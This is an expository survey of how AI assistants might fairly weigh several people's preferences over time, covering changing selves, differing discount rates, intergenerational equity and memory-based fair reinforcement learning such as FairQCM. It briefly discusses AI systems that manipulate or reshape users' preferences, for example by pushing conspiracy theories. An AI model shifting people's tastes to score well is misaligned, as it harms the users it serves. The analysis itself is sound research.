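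They also prove that any choice can be written as an ordinary Markov decision process. The state contains the entire history, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the chosen score. All three columns of the dinner table can be written this way, so the fact that a standard model can express a choice is no reason to prefer it.

The structure of the problem does not settle whose values should count either. Carroll and colleagues give two examples that are mathematically identical. In one, an AI system can show a man conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman off the couch. The man as he is now and the woman while tired both give the AI's action a reward of −100 and being left alone a reward of 10. Once he is a believer and she has energy, they give the action 100 and being left alone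 −100. Many people would side with the man's original self and the woman's later one, so any general rule that looks only at the structure must go against one of these judgements.

The obvious objection is that if the man and the woman really differ, the model should include the difference, such as whether the later self was well informed. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle, but they doubt that anyone could list all such facts in advance and get people to report them reliably, particularly for a system that works in many areas of life at once.

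One underlying preference may explain both of Ann's tastes. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and Carroll and colleagues agree that this shouldn't normally count as a change in reward function. Perhaps Ann likes whatever she hasn't eaten recently. In that case a reward function that depends on the history describes her completely, and $k$ no longer matters. But if she has changed her mind about food, or about something more serious such as eating animals, there may be no such function. Carroll and colleagues suspect that even if each person had a "true" reward function, no method of learning from behaviour or ratings would recover it.

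### Earlier and later selves

Philosophers discussed the same choice as a problem about how one person should live. Carroll and colleagues credit Derek Parfit as one of the first to ask what changing selves imply for rationality. By their account, Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contrasts two theories. Under the *present-aim theory*, people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to later ones. Under the *self-interest theory*, they should do what will be best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they now want. The present-aim theory roughly corresponds to judging every step by the taste at the start. Carroll and colleagues find no clear counterpart for the self-interest theory, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify whose standard applies.

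There are good reasons to side with the present self. The person who eats tonight's dinner is Ann as she is tonight, so it seems odd to ask anyone else whether it was good. Overruling her also looks paternalistic. If she asks for Indian food and the assistant books Thai because she wanted it in spring, it has ignored an adult's clear instruction about her own dinner. Parfit also described the ideal of a "timeless" concern for one's life as a whole, but thought it impossible in practice because people live in time and every evaluation is made at some particular moment. An assistant that models all of Ann's selves might get closer to that ideal than she can, but its designers would still have to choose how much weight to give each self.

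However, people couldn't ask an assistant for help keeping a resolution if it always sided with their present selves. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, her first one was pointless, but if it holds her to the first, it may enforce a wish that she has abandoned for good reasons.

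A case adapted from Parfit shows how bad the second outcome can be. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that judges everything by his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, though he gives each further day as a poet a reward of −10.

One could instead trust the latest self, on the grounds that people's judgements tend to improve with experience. Carroll and colleagues describe a related position held by Krister Bykvist, that a person deciding about the future should consider how each person they might become would evaluate the life they would then be living. They object that this assumes future selves are trustworthy. A later self who believes conspiracy theories, for example, approves of everything that led him to believe them.

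Some philosophers conclude that reason can't settle such decisions. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that a decision big enough to change who someone is also changes the basis on which they would judge it, and L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard took similar views. Richard Pettigrew disagrees in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where he proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utility functions of their past, present and future selves. The present self can have the most weight without having all of it, so the question becomes how much weight each self should get.

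Paul was not convinced. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework makes significant progress, but they raise two objections to using it for long series of decisions. First, if people choose new weights at each decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. Suppose Ann always gives most of the weight to her current taste. In January she buys a prepaid card for four Thai dinners. By March her taste has changed, and she throws the card away with two dinners left. Second, Carroll and colleagues doubt that the weights are separate from the utilities. The man's present horror of conspiracy theories may already include his view of how much his happiness as a believer should count, so weighting that happiness again would count that view twice.

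The dinner table raises another difficulty. Give Ann's Thai-loving self a weight of $w$ and her Indian-loving self $1-w$, and let each judge all four dinners. The top two plans both give her

$$2w+2(1-w)=2$$

for any $w$. Averaging over selves doesn't separate the perfect order from the worst one, unless each self cares mainly about the dinners that she herself eats.

Counting each person at each time as a separate individual, as Klassen and colleagues do for friends whose tastes never change, involves the same choice. Ann's tastes do change, so suppose the product has one factor for each of her two selves and one for Bob. If each self judges only her own two dinners, starting with Indian food scores 0 × 0 × 2 = 0 and starting with Thai food scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If each self judges all four dinners, both plans score 8.

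I think the best default for restaurant bookings is to judge each dinner by the taste of the person who eats it. Little carries over from one evening to the next, and people have little reason to mind what an earlier or later self eats. This rule is much less convincing for choices like the poet's, where an earlier self's decision determines what kind of life a later self has. It also gives a system an incentive to change people's tastes, a danger that recurs across the eight possible objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

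### Patient and impatient stakeholders

Timing can cause problems even if nobody's tastes change, because people differ in how much they care about the future. If Bob has a discount factor of 0.5 and Ann has one of 0.9, a good dinner at the next step is worth half as much as one now to Bob, and nine-tenths as much to Ann.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) starts with a puzzle about procrastination. At each step, an agent either plays or works. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up the discounted rewards of each kind, then adding the two totals.

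| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It repeats this forever and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis presents work and play as two aims of one agent, but the mathematics is the same if the aims belong to two people. Suppose Bob wants play and Ann wants work. Every day the assistant sides with Bob and plans to side with Ann on all later days, so Ann never gets what she wants, even though each decision is reasonable by the assistant's own calculation.

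To find out whether a better rule could avoid this, Pitis lists conditions that a combined preference should meet. It should follow the standard axioms for choice under risk. It should be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that the option it ranks highest today for tomorrow is still the one it ranks highest tomorrow. If every individual is indifferent between two options, it should be indifferent too. The rule should also work for any combination of individual preferences and take account of everyone's.

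The condition about indifference leads back to Harsanyi's theorem, by which the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the values to Ann and Bob of everything from tomorrow on, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ their weights. Today, the assistant values the plan for that period at

$$w_A\gamma_A V_A+w_B\gamma_B V_B$$

because each person discounts it by one step. Tomorrow it will value the same plan at

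$$w_AV_A+w_BV_B$$

These expressions rank all possible plans in the same order only if $\gamma_A=\gamma_B$. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, Bob's share of the weight jumps back up overnight, which is why the assistant keeps changing its plan. Pitis proves that, in general, when discount factors can differ, no combined preference that ignores the history meets all the conditions.

Consistency returns if the weights are allowed to change. After each step, the rule multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor:

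$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\gamma_i$$

Ann and Bob start with equal weights. After $n$ steps, Bob's share of the total is $0.5^n/(0.5^n+0.9^n)$.

| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's share | 50% | 36% | 24% | 15% | 9% | 5% |

The combined reward is non-Markovian, even though Ann's and Bob's own rewards are Markovian. With constant discount factors, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed. Pitis also allows the factors to vary with the state and action, in which case the weights also depend on the path taken. In either case, the system can store one additional number per stakeholder instead of the whole history.

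This solution is consistent but hard to call fair. Suppose the dinners go on indefinitely, each suits either Ann or Bob, and a suitable dinner is worth 1 to either of them. At the first dinner their weights are equal, so the assistant can give it to Bob. Ann has more weight at every later dinner and gets all of them. By Bob's own discounting on the first day, this is not a terrible deal, since the first dinner alone is worth half as much to him as having every dinner. But on the sixth evening he wants a good meal as much as he did on the first, and the assistant gives him 5% of the weight because of how little he cared about that evening on the first day.

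Dynamic consistency therefore favors earlier selves over later ones. Pitis notes that, together with some mild axioms, it implies a "first period dictatorship", in which preferences at the first step are decisive for all time. Even if we treat each moment as a separate decision-maker with a positive weight, some finite number of early decision-makers still settles everything when the sequence is infinite and utilities are bounded. Pitis takes this as a strong case against relying on dynamic consistency for long-term policies, since people today should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

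A designer could avoid the impossibility by imposing one discount factor on everybody, but this would override how much people say they care about the future. Pitis leaves open whether some "objective" rate could justify this. Alternatively, the system could follow one plan for a fixed number of steps and then reset the weights. In the procrastination example, someone who plays once and then works for 30 steps is already better off than someone who always works, whatever happens afterwards. But resetting every 30 steps would also bring back a day of play each time.

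Pitis prefers a gradual version called *historical discounting*. After each step, the system mixes the weights inherited from earlier steps with the weights that people would start with today. A number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 sets the inherited share. Historical discounting gradually reduces the influence of earlier planners, whereas past discounting in fairness research makes old gains and losses count less over time.

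To test the idea, Pitis supposed that over the first ten steps the procrastinating agent gradually comes to value playing only once in every ten steps. The table gives the best plan for several settings of $\eta$, and each plan's value by the agent's standards at the first step.

| $\eta$ | Best plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
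| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

At $\eta=0.98$, the first self gives up only 0.002 of its value, and the later self eventually gets the life it wants, though it still waits about forty steps after its values have finished changing. The first self loses so little because it discounts the distant future heavily. Someone who cares a lot about what happens in fifty years, such as the founder of a religious charity, would lose much more. The example also has only one agent and invented numbers, so we can't use it to decide how large $\eta$ should be for real people.

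### People who live at different times

Over a long enough period, new stakeholders replace the original ones. Klassen and colleagues mention this in passing and refer to economists who study how to combine the welfare of different generations.

Many utilitarians have held that when a person lives should not affect how much that person counts. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, examines whether this view can be put into practice for an endless series of generations. A *utility stream* is a list $x=(x_1,x_2,\dots)$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each generation. The task is to rank all such streams so that swapping the numbers of any two generations never changes a stream's rank, and a stream in which every generation is better off always ranks higher.

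The familiar rules fail when there are infinitely many generations. Suppose generation $n$ has a utility of $1/n$ in one stream and $1/(2n)$ in another, so everybody is twice as well off in the first. Both sums are infinite and both long-run averages are zero, so neither measure distinguishes the streams. Judging by the worst off doesn't either, because utility falls towards zero in both. A discounted sum ranks the first stream higher, but it gives earlier generations more weight.

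Another rule, the overtaking criterion, ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually stays ahead by some margin. It handles this example but can't compare 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the first stream's lead keeps returning to zero.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there is a complete ranking of endless sequences that treats all generations equally and always favours improvements for everyone. His proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Zame proves that any such proof must rely on a principle of this kind. No ranking that meets both requirements is measurable, in the technical sense that probability theory requires, and nobody can explicitly define a ranking and prove from the standard axioms that it meets them. A programmer therefore could not write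 an extended aggregation function that meets both requirements for an endless sequence.

Zame wrongly claimed that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. In a correction with the same title, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) presented a ranking that puts one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame's proof relied on a step that is valid only for measurable sets. Greinecker and Nielsen confirm that his other theorems stand, because his proofs of them use the faulty result only for measurable sets. It therefore remains impossible to write such a ranking down.

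Economists have therefore looked for rules that give up some equality to be usable. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, requires only that neither the present nor the future alone determine society's choices. Pitis describes this approach as giving weight to both early generations and the long-run average.

Ngo Van Long's proposal is the subject of *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* (2007). It combines Jeremy Bentham's principle of adding up welfare with Rawls's concern for the worst off. In its usual form, the score is

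$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{t}\beta^{t-1}u_t+\lambda\min_t u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the utility of generation $t$, $\beta$ is a discount factor below 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much the worst-off generation counts. For an endless series, the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum.

Suppose there are three generations and $\beta=0.5$. One policy gives them utilities of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 6. The discounted sums are 15.25 and 10.5, and the minimums are 1 and 6. The first policy scores higher if $\lambda$ is below about 0.49, and the second scores higher above that. The minimum protects the third generation from being sacrificed for the other two, which the discounted sum alone would allow. The rule still isn't neutral between generations, since swapping the first and third generations' utilities usually changes the score. Choosing $\lambda$ and $\beta$ requires moral judgments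 that the formula doesn't provide.

With a finite number of generations, the impossibility disappears. The sum of utilities treats every generation equally, favours improvements for everyone, and ranks all possible streams, as does the product if all utilities are positive. Klassen and colleagues define their extended aggregation function for finite lists of assessments, so Zame's theorems don't apply to it. An assistant that books a hundred dinners can give each a hundredth of the weight, but equal positive weights on infinitely many dinners would add up to an infinite total.

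But somebody then has to choose the last date, and that choice excludes everyone who lives after it and can decide the outcome. If the first generation gives up 1 unit so that each later generation can gain 0.01, the sacrifice raises the total when more than 101 generations are counted and lowers it when fewer are.

The last date is often uncertain. If there is a 10% chance after every dinner that the friends will stop using the assistant, the dinner $t$ steps from now takes place with probability $0.9^t$. Maximising the expected number of suitable dinners is then the same as using a discount factor of 0.9. The assistant gives later dinners less weight only because they may never happen. The factor is the same for Ann and Bob, so this discounting doesn't cause the inconsistency that Pitis describes.

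People who arrive late create a more practical problem for temporal pluralism schemes, because the status function has to give a number even for stakeholders who haven't joined yet. If a sixth friend joins the group after the first ten dinners, her count at the first assessment is zero, which makes the whole product zero however well the assistant treats her later. Leaving her out of that assessment avoids the zero, but she then has fewer factors in the product than the others, and each friend's number of factors affects how much the assistant gains by pleasing them.

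## Acting fairly over time requires memory

To score well under such a scheme, an assistant has to choose each dinner based on the earlier ones. Suppose Ann and Bob have four dinners together, each of which suits only one of them. The state records only which restaurants have a free table tonight, and both of their favourites do. The assistant should book for Bob if Ann got her way on the last two evenings, and for Ann if Bob did. But the state is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the state can't tell them apart. It can favour the same person every time, which gives a final Nash welfare of 0, or toss a coin each evening, which gives 3 on average, but it can't take turns, which would give 4.

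If the state includes the date, the assistant can book for Ann on odd evenings and for Bob on even ones, and reach 4 without any record of the past. This works only if nothing goes wrong. If Bob's restaurant cancels on the second evening and they end up at Ann's favourite, the assistant will still book for Ann on the third evening, although she is already two dinners ahead.

### Adding a memory to the state

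Alamdari and colleagues solve this with *memory augmentation*, a version of an old idea in planning research. The designer specifies a finite set of possible memory contents, an initial content, and a rule $\mu$ that updates the memory after every action:

$$m_{t+1}=\mu(m_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The pair $\langle s_t,m_t\rangle$ then replaces the state. The memory doesn't change how likely the restaurants are to have free tables. For Ann and Bob, the memory could count the dinners that have suited each of them. "Both favourites free, Ann 2, Bob 0" and "both favourites free, Ann 0, Bob 2" are then different states, so an ordinary policy can book Bob's favourite in the first and Ann's in the second.

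If the pair determines everyone's status numbers, the designer can compute their combined welfare after each step and use it as the reward. If the scheme's score is also a discounted sum of these rewards, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function. Standard reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from rewards by trial and error, then works without modification.

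The welfare function determines how much the memory must hold. If the score is minus the gap between Ann's and Bob's tallies, the memory only needs to record who is ahead and by how much, since 3–1 and 23–21 get the same score and require the same correction. Nash welfare, the product of the tallies, also depends on how large they are. One more dinner for Bob doubles the product at 3–1 but raises it by only about 5% at 23–21, so the memory needs both counts. If welfare is assessed periodically, the memory also needs a counter that resets every $p$ steps.

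### What a finite memory can support

Alamdari and colleagues prove exactly which status functions a finite memory can support. They call a status function *value-regular* if it meets two conditions. First, it has only finitely many possible outputs, where each output is a list of everybody's status numbers. Second, for each output, a finite state machine (the same kind of device as a reward machine) can recognise the histories that lead to it.

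Two theorems together show that a status function is value-regular exactly when the designer can compute everyone's status from the present state and a finite memory. The proof that every value-regular function has such a memory runs one machine for each possible output in parallel and stores the current node of every machine in the memory. At any moment exactly one machine accepts the history so far, which identifies the current output. The proof of the converse uses the finitely many pairs of state and memory as the nodes of the machines.

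"Who had the last suitable dinner?" passes the test because two nodes are enough. The total number of suitable dinners fails because it has no upper limit. Discounted reward totals usually fail too, even though they are bounded. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of 0 or 1, there are $2^n$ possible totals after $n$ steps.

Even a finite list of outputs can require unlimited memory. Suppose a person's status is 1 if they are ahead and 0 otherwise. For Ann and Bob there are only three possible outputs: Ann is ahead, Bob is ahead, or they are level. But telling which one applies requires tracking the difference between their dinner tallies, and no machine with a fixed number of nodes can do that if the difference can grow without limit.

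Alamdari and colleagues point out that a designer can often store the totals anyway, because real assistants don't run forever. The five friends need only five numbers, which are easy to store. But a system that learns by trial and error also has to find out what to do for each combination of those numbers. If each dinner suits at most one friend, there are 53,130 possible combinations within the first 20 dinners and about 97 million within the first 100.

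### Replaying an experience with a different memory

FairQCM, short for "Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories", is the algorithm that Alamdari and colleagues designed to speed this up. It builds on Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a number $Q(x,a)$ for every state $x$ and action $a$. This number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the system takes action $a$ in state $x$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. When an action leads to a reward $r$ and a new state $x'$, the method moves $Q(x,a)$ a little towards

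$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')$$

In FairQCM, $x$ is the pair of state and memory, and each step goes as follows.

1. The system selects some memory contents other than the real one.
2. It takes an action and records the old state, the action, the new state and the reward.
3. For each alternative memory, it keeps the states and the action as they were, uses $\mu$ to work out what the next memory would have been, and computes the reward that would have followed.
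4. It updates $Q$ with the real experience and all the invented ones.

Suppose the tally is 3–1 in Ann's favour and the assistant books for Bob. The tally becomes 3–2, and the reward under Nash welfare is 6. The assistant can also learn about a situation it has never been in by replaying the same evening as if the tally had been 1–3. Booking for Bob would then make the tally 1–4 and the reward 4.

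The replay is legitimate because the restaurant would have honoured the booking whatever the tally was. The system must also choose the alternative memories before it knows the outcome. If it invented extra experiences only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with this precaution, the table version of FairQCM converges to the correct values with probability 1 under the usual conditions for Q-learning, which include trying every action in every state again and again.

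Step 3 requires the designer to compute everyone's status under an imagined past. This is easy for goods, because a doughnut adds one to a customer's count whatever the count was, but harder for satisfaction. If Bob would have rated tonight's dinner differently after losing five evenings in a row, a replay that copies his real rating creates a false experience. He might also have stopped coming, so the state would need to include whatever makes him stay away.

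### Doughnuts and loans

In the first simulation, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and a server gives it to one of five customers. Each customer has an 80% chance of being at the counter, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted, so a rotation that ignored who was there would waste about a fifth of the doughnuts. The reward at each step is zero if the server wastes the doughnut. Otherwise, it is the logarithm of the Nash welfare of the customers' doughnut counts, with 1 added to each count.

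All the learning systems used neural networks in place of a table. They differed in their memories:

| System | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full | Every customer's count |
| Min | Every count minus the lowest count |
| Reset | Every count, set back to zero whenever all are equal |
| RNN | No designed memory, but a recurrent network that learns what to retain |
| FairQCM | Every customer's count, with replays |

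The comparison also included a random server and a hand-written rule for taking turns optimally. FairQCM added up to 32 invented experiences per step, in which each customer had received one or two more doughnuts than in reality. Over 1,000 episodes, averaged across ten runs, it reached higher Nash welfare than the other learning systems. The recurrent network beat some of the designed memories and stopped wasting doughnuts sooner. FairQCM ranked the same in a smaller version with three customers, 12 steps and an actual table.

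Full and FairQCM had the same memory, so the difference between them comes from training. FairQCM also trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for Full. The comparison therefore shows that replays reduce the amount of real experience needed, but not that they reduce computing. Needing less real experience matters if every mistake leaves someone without dinner. This shop didn't need a learning system, though, because the hand-written rule was already optimal.

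The second simulation is the bank with four possible borrowers in two groups. At each of 40 steps, the bank's score is minus the difference between the two groups' numbers of loans. A borrower's credit score is their probability of repaying, and it starts at 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B. Repayment earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's credit score by 0.1, while default loses the bank 1 and lowers the credit score by 0.1. The first loan to someone in group A therefore breaks even on average, while one to someone in group B earns 0.8. The bank takes a penalty of 400 at the end if its profit margin is below 10%, so it has a reason to favour group B.

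Here Full's memory held both groups' totals, and Min's held only the lead, which is all this score depends on. FairQCM also used the lead, and it replayed each loan with up to ten other values of the lead. It again achieved the best fairness scores, and every system met the profit target. The pattern was similar when Alamdari and colleagues let credit scores change by random amounts.

### Schemes that FairQCM cannot handle

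FairQCM works only if the score is a sum over time of one welfare number per step, each computed from the present state and memory. That excludes every extended aggregation function that summarises each person's history before it compares people, including the rule that ranks ABBA above ABAB. It also excludes judging a trajectory by its worst moment. Periodic assessment is possible in an undiscounted version with a fixed end, as long as the memory also determines when the assessments happen.

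The product of all status numbers at all assessments, which Klassen and colleagues use for their five friends, is also not a sum, but its logarithm is. The two rank finished trajectories the same way as long as no status number is zero. When outcomes depend on chance, they can rank plans differently. For example, a plan that certainly scores 4 is worse on average than an even chance of 1 or 9, which averages 5. But the average logarithm is 1.39 for the certain plan and 1.10 for the gamble, so a system that maximises the average logarithm chooses the certain plan.

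In principle, a larger memory removes many of these limits. To use the rule that prefers ABBA, the assistant could store each person's accumulated unfairness along with the current counts, and receive the whole score as a reward after the last dinner. But then it gets no feedback until the end, so after a hundred dinners it has to work out which bookings were mistakes.

### Letting old gains fade

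Ashwin Kumar and William Yeoh argue in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* that complete tallies are themselves the obstacle to learning when the number of steps is large. They replace each person's total with a fading one. If $u_t$ is what the person gains at step $t$, the remembered total is

$$Z_t=\gamma_pZ_{t-1}+u_t$$

where $\gamma_p$ is the past discount factor. At $\gamma_p=1$ this is the complete tally, which they call *perfect recall*, and at $\gamma_p=0$ only the current step counts. In between, a gain from $k$ steps ago has a weight of $\gamma_p^k$. If nobody can gain more than $u_{\max}$ in one step, then adding up the weights gives

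$$Z_t\le u_{\max}\left(1+\gamma_p+\gamma_p^2+\dots\right)=\frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma_p}$$

With gains of at most 1 and $\gamma_p=0.9$, the remembered total never exceeds 10, while the complete tally can reach 1,000 after 1,000 steps and keep growing.

Kumar and Yeoh measure the benefit by dividing the possible totals into a grid. If ten people's totals are rounded to whole numbers, the complete tallies can form about $1{,}000^{10}$ combinations after 1,000 steps, while the fading totals can form only about $10^{10}$, however long the process lasts. Ten billion combinations are still too many to try one by one.

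A bounded total is also not a finite memory as the theorems on value-regularity define it, because it can take infinitely many values between 0 and 10. A finite memory has to round the total, and rounding can stop old gains from fading. For example, if the total is rounded to one decimal place, 0.4 becomes 0.36 after a step without gains and then rounds back to 0.4, so the old gain never disappears.

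Storing each person's average gain instead of the total would keep the numbers small, but updating the average also requires the number of steps, which grows without limit. If Ann has liked all her dinners and dislikes the next one, her average falls to 0.5 if that is her second dinner and to 0.99 if it is her hundredth. In the discounted version of the average, older steps count for less, as older gains do, so the step count never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma_p)$. The newest gain therefore always has a weight of at least $1-\gamma_p$, whereas in an ordinary average its weight shrinks towards zero.

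### Learning over ten thousand steps

To test this, Kumar and Yeoh simulated dividing two indivisible resources among ten people at each step. They drew each person's potential gain from a resource at random at every step, between 0.8 and 1 for two advantaged people and between 0 and 1 for the other eight. Always giving the resources to the advantaged two would produce an average total gain of 1.8 per step but leave the other eight with nothing.

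The allocator chose one of the 45 possible pairs of people at each step. Its reward was 10% the immediate gain and 90% the change in social welfare (Rawlsian in some runs, Nash in others) computed from the remembered totals. Kumar and Yeoh trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for a million steps per run. They compared past discount factors of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps and ten runs of each combination. They measured inequality by the Gini index of the complete, undiscounted totals, so past gains counted in full even when the allocator discounted them.

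Without memory, inequality was high throughout. The gain settled at about 1.8 per step, so Kumar and Yeoh conclude that the allocator kept choosing the two advantaged people. Perfect recall worked well up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 it was no better than having no memory. The discounted versions could still learn at every length, though the best discount factor depended on the welfare function. A factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but Rawlsian welfare required 0.99 because the minimum often doesn't change when somebody receives a resource, so the allocator gets a learning signal less often. A factor of 0.999, equivalent to a memory of roughly 1,000 steps, performed much like perfect recall up to that length and better beyond it.

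These results show how fast a system learns, not that complete tallies are unusable. A rule that gives both resources to the two people with the lowest totals needs only ten stored numbers and would keep the totals close together over any length of time. A million training steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh note that some of the poorly performing allocators appeared to be catching up near the end of training.

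Kumar and Yeoh also didn't test a memory like Min, which stores only how far each person is ahead of the worst off. Under a fair policy, these leads stay small even as the totals grow. They use a theorem from control theory to show that a linear memory must fade to stay bounded for every possible sequence of gains. But a policy that always helps whoever is behind prevents the sequences in which leads grow. An untrained policy might not prevent them, so a memory of leads could still cause problems early in training.

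### The person who arrives late

Kumar and Yeoh also argue that forgetting can be fairer. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. With perfect recall, the allocator might give Bob most of the resources until he has caught up. They suggest this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from him while he was absent.

Suppose one item worth 1 is available at each step, and it goes to whichever of Alice and Bob has the lower remembered total. The table shows how many items in a row Bob gets when he arrives after Alice has been alone for 10 or 1,000 steps. The half-life is the number of steps it takes for a past gain to lose half its weight.

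| $\gamma_p$ | Half-life in steps | Largest possible total | Items for Bob after 10 steps | Items for Bob after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 10 | 69 |
| 1 | none | none | 10 | 1,000 |

If Bob really was absent, the bottom row looks absurd. Alice would get nothing for 1,000 steps because of a time when nobody else wanted the items. At $\gamma_p=0.9$, she would wait seven steps.

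But the allocator would follow the same policy if Bob had been there all along and it had ignored him, because Alice's total would be the same and Bob's would still be zero. At $\gamma_p=0.9$, it would make up for 1,000 steps of neglect with seven items. In general, the largest debt that anyone can build up takes only one half-life to clear, rounded up to a whole step. The allocator therefore has to give someone hardly more after neglecting them for 1,000 steps than after neglecting them for 50.

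Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological findings that people care less about distant events and become more willing to forgive as time passes. This may explain why an allocator with a short memory would seem reasonable to many people, but a general tendency to forgive doesn't entitle a machine to forgive on Bob's behalf. Kumar and Yeoh accept that complete records matter in fields such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where the aim is to correct historical disparities.

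Answering the two objections requires opposite changes to $\gamma_p$ only because the memory doesn't record when Bob arrived. If it did, the allocator could start him at Alice's current total and keep complete tallies from then on. The late Bob would then take turns with Alice from the day he arrives, and the neglected Bob would get everything he is owed. The sixth friend, who joins a group after ten dinners, could likewise start with the average of the others' counts instead of a zero that makes the whole product zero.

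Starting credits can be exploited on a service with anonymous accounts, where someone who has done better than average could leave and rejoin to get a lower count. They can also overlook unfair exclusion. If Bob was absent because nobody had told him about the items, his absence may be the wrong that needs correcting, and his arrival date doesn't show that. An arrival date is still a better basis than $\gamma_p$ for treating newcomers fairly. Fading is easier to defend for small, frequent goods such as restaurant bookings, since few people would want compensation for a dinner they missed three years ago.

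### Newer methods

More recent methods still record what people have already received, but aim to leave the choice of welfare function until later. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) adds accumulated rewards to the state so that a policy can respond to past inequality. It uses the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts people from worst off to best off, multiplies their totals by decreasing weights, and adds up the results. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a tally of 2–0 for Ann, a dinner for Bob raises this score to 1.3, while another for Ann raises it to only 0.9. One network learns policies for many weightings, so a user can choose later how much extra weight to give the worst off.

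Another method leaves an existing policy unchanged. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a policy already trained to maximise total reward is too expensive to retrain. They train a second network, QFair, on records of how the original policy behaves. QFair uses what each person has received so far to estimate how much each possible action would contribute to welfare. At each step, the system multiplies the original policy's action probabilities by factors based on these estimates. They report that this made outcomes considerably fairer in several simulated domains and preserved most of the original performance. But multiplication can't raise a probability of zero, so if the original policy would never book Bob's restaurant, QFair can't make the assistant book it.

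Both papers apply the welfare function to each person's expected total, whereas the older measure from Alamdari and colleagues averages the fairness scores of the actual trajectories. The two measures can differ greatly when chance is involved. Judged by expected totals, a single coin toss that decides all four of Ann and Bob's dinners is as fair as taking turns. The later of the two papers argues that averaging the welfare of outcomes can't guarantee fairness, because welfare functions of this kind are not linear. But the older measure seems better for friends who will have only one series of dinners. It also gives the clearest reason for memory, since a fresh coin toss every evening already makes the expected totals equal without it.

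### What to store when tastes change

None of the experiments by Alamdari and colleagues or by Kumar and Yeoh includes a person who changes their mind. The customers always want doughnuts, and every loan counts the same. In the simulation with ten people, the value of a resource varies from step to step but is always drawn from the same distribution, and the allocator observes it exactly. These experiments test how to share goods among people with fixed preferences, and one running total per person is a sensible memory for that purpose.

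A running total can still work for temporal pluralism if the assistant also knows Ann's current taste and judges each dinner by her taste on that evening. The total isn't enough if the assistant judges all her past dinners by her latest taste. Suppose Ann has had two dinners that suited her and now wants only Indian food. If both were Thai, her status falls to zero. If she used to like both cuisines and had one of each, it falls to one. The old total was two in both cases, so no rule can compute the new status from it.

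The remedy is to store the meals themselves, as a count for each cuisine. Since the friends eat together, they can share one set of counts, and the assistant can recalculate everybody's status whenever someone's taste changes. Fading would also work on these counts. It would have an additional justification that Kumar and Yeoh don't mention, because older meals may be weak evidence of how well the assistant serves Ann's current tastes. But Bob's old disappointments would fade at the same rate, even if his tastes have never changed.

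## Voting rules that compensate those who lost before

An assistant that remembers who has had their way still needs a rule for using that record to make the next decision. A learning algorithm can find one by trial and error, but voting theorists write such rules by hand and prove what they guarantee. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) studied groups that vote repeatedly on questions that may change each time. At every vote, each person approves one or more options. Most of the rules he considered give people weights that depend on how earlier votes went, then choose the option whose supporters have the highest total weight.

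### Ten dinners for five friends

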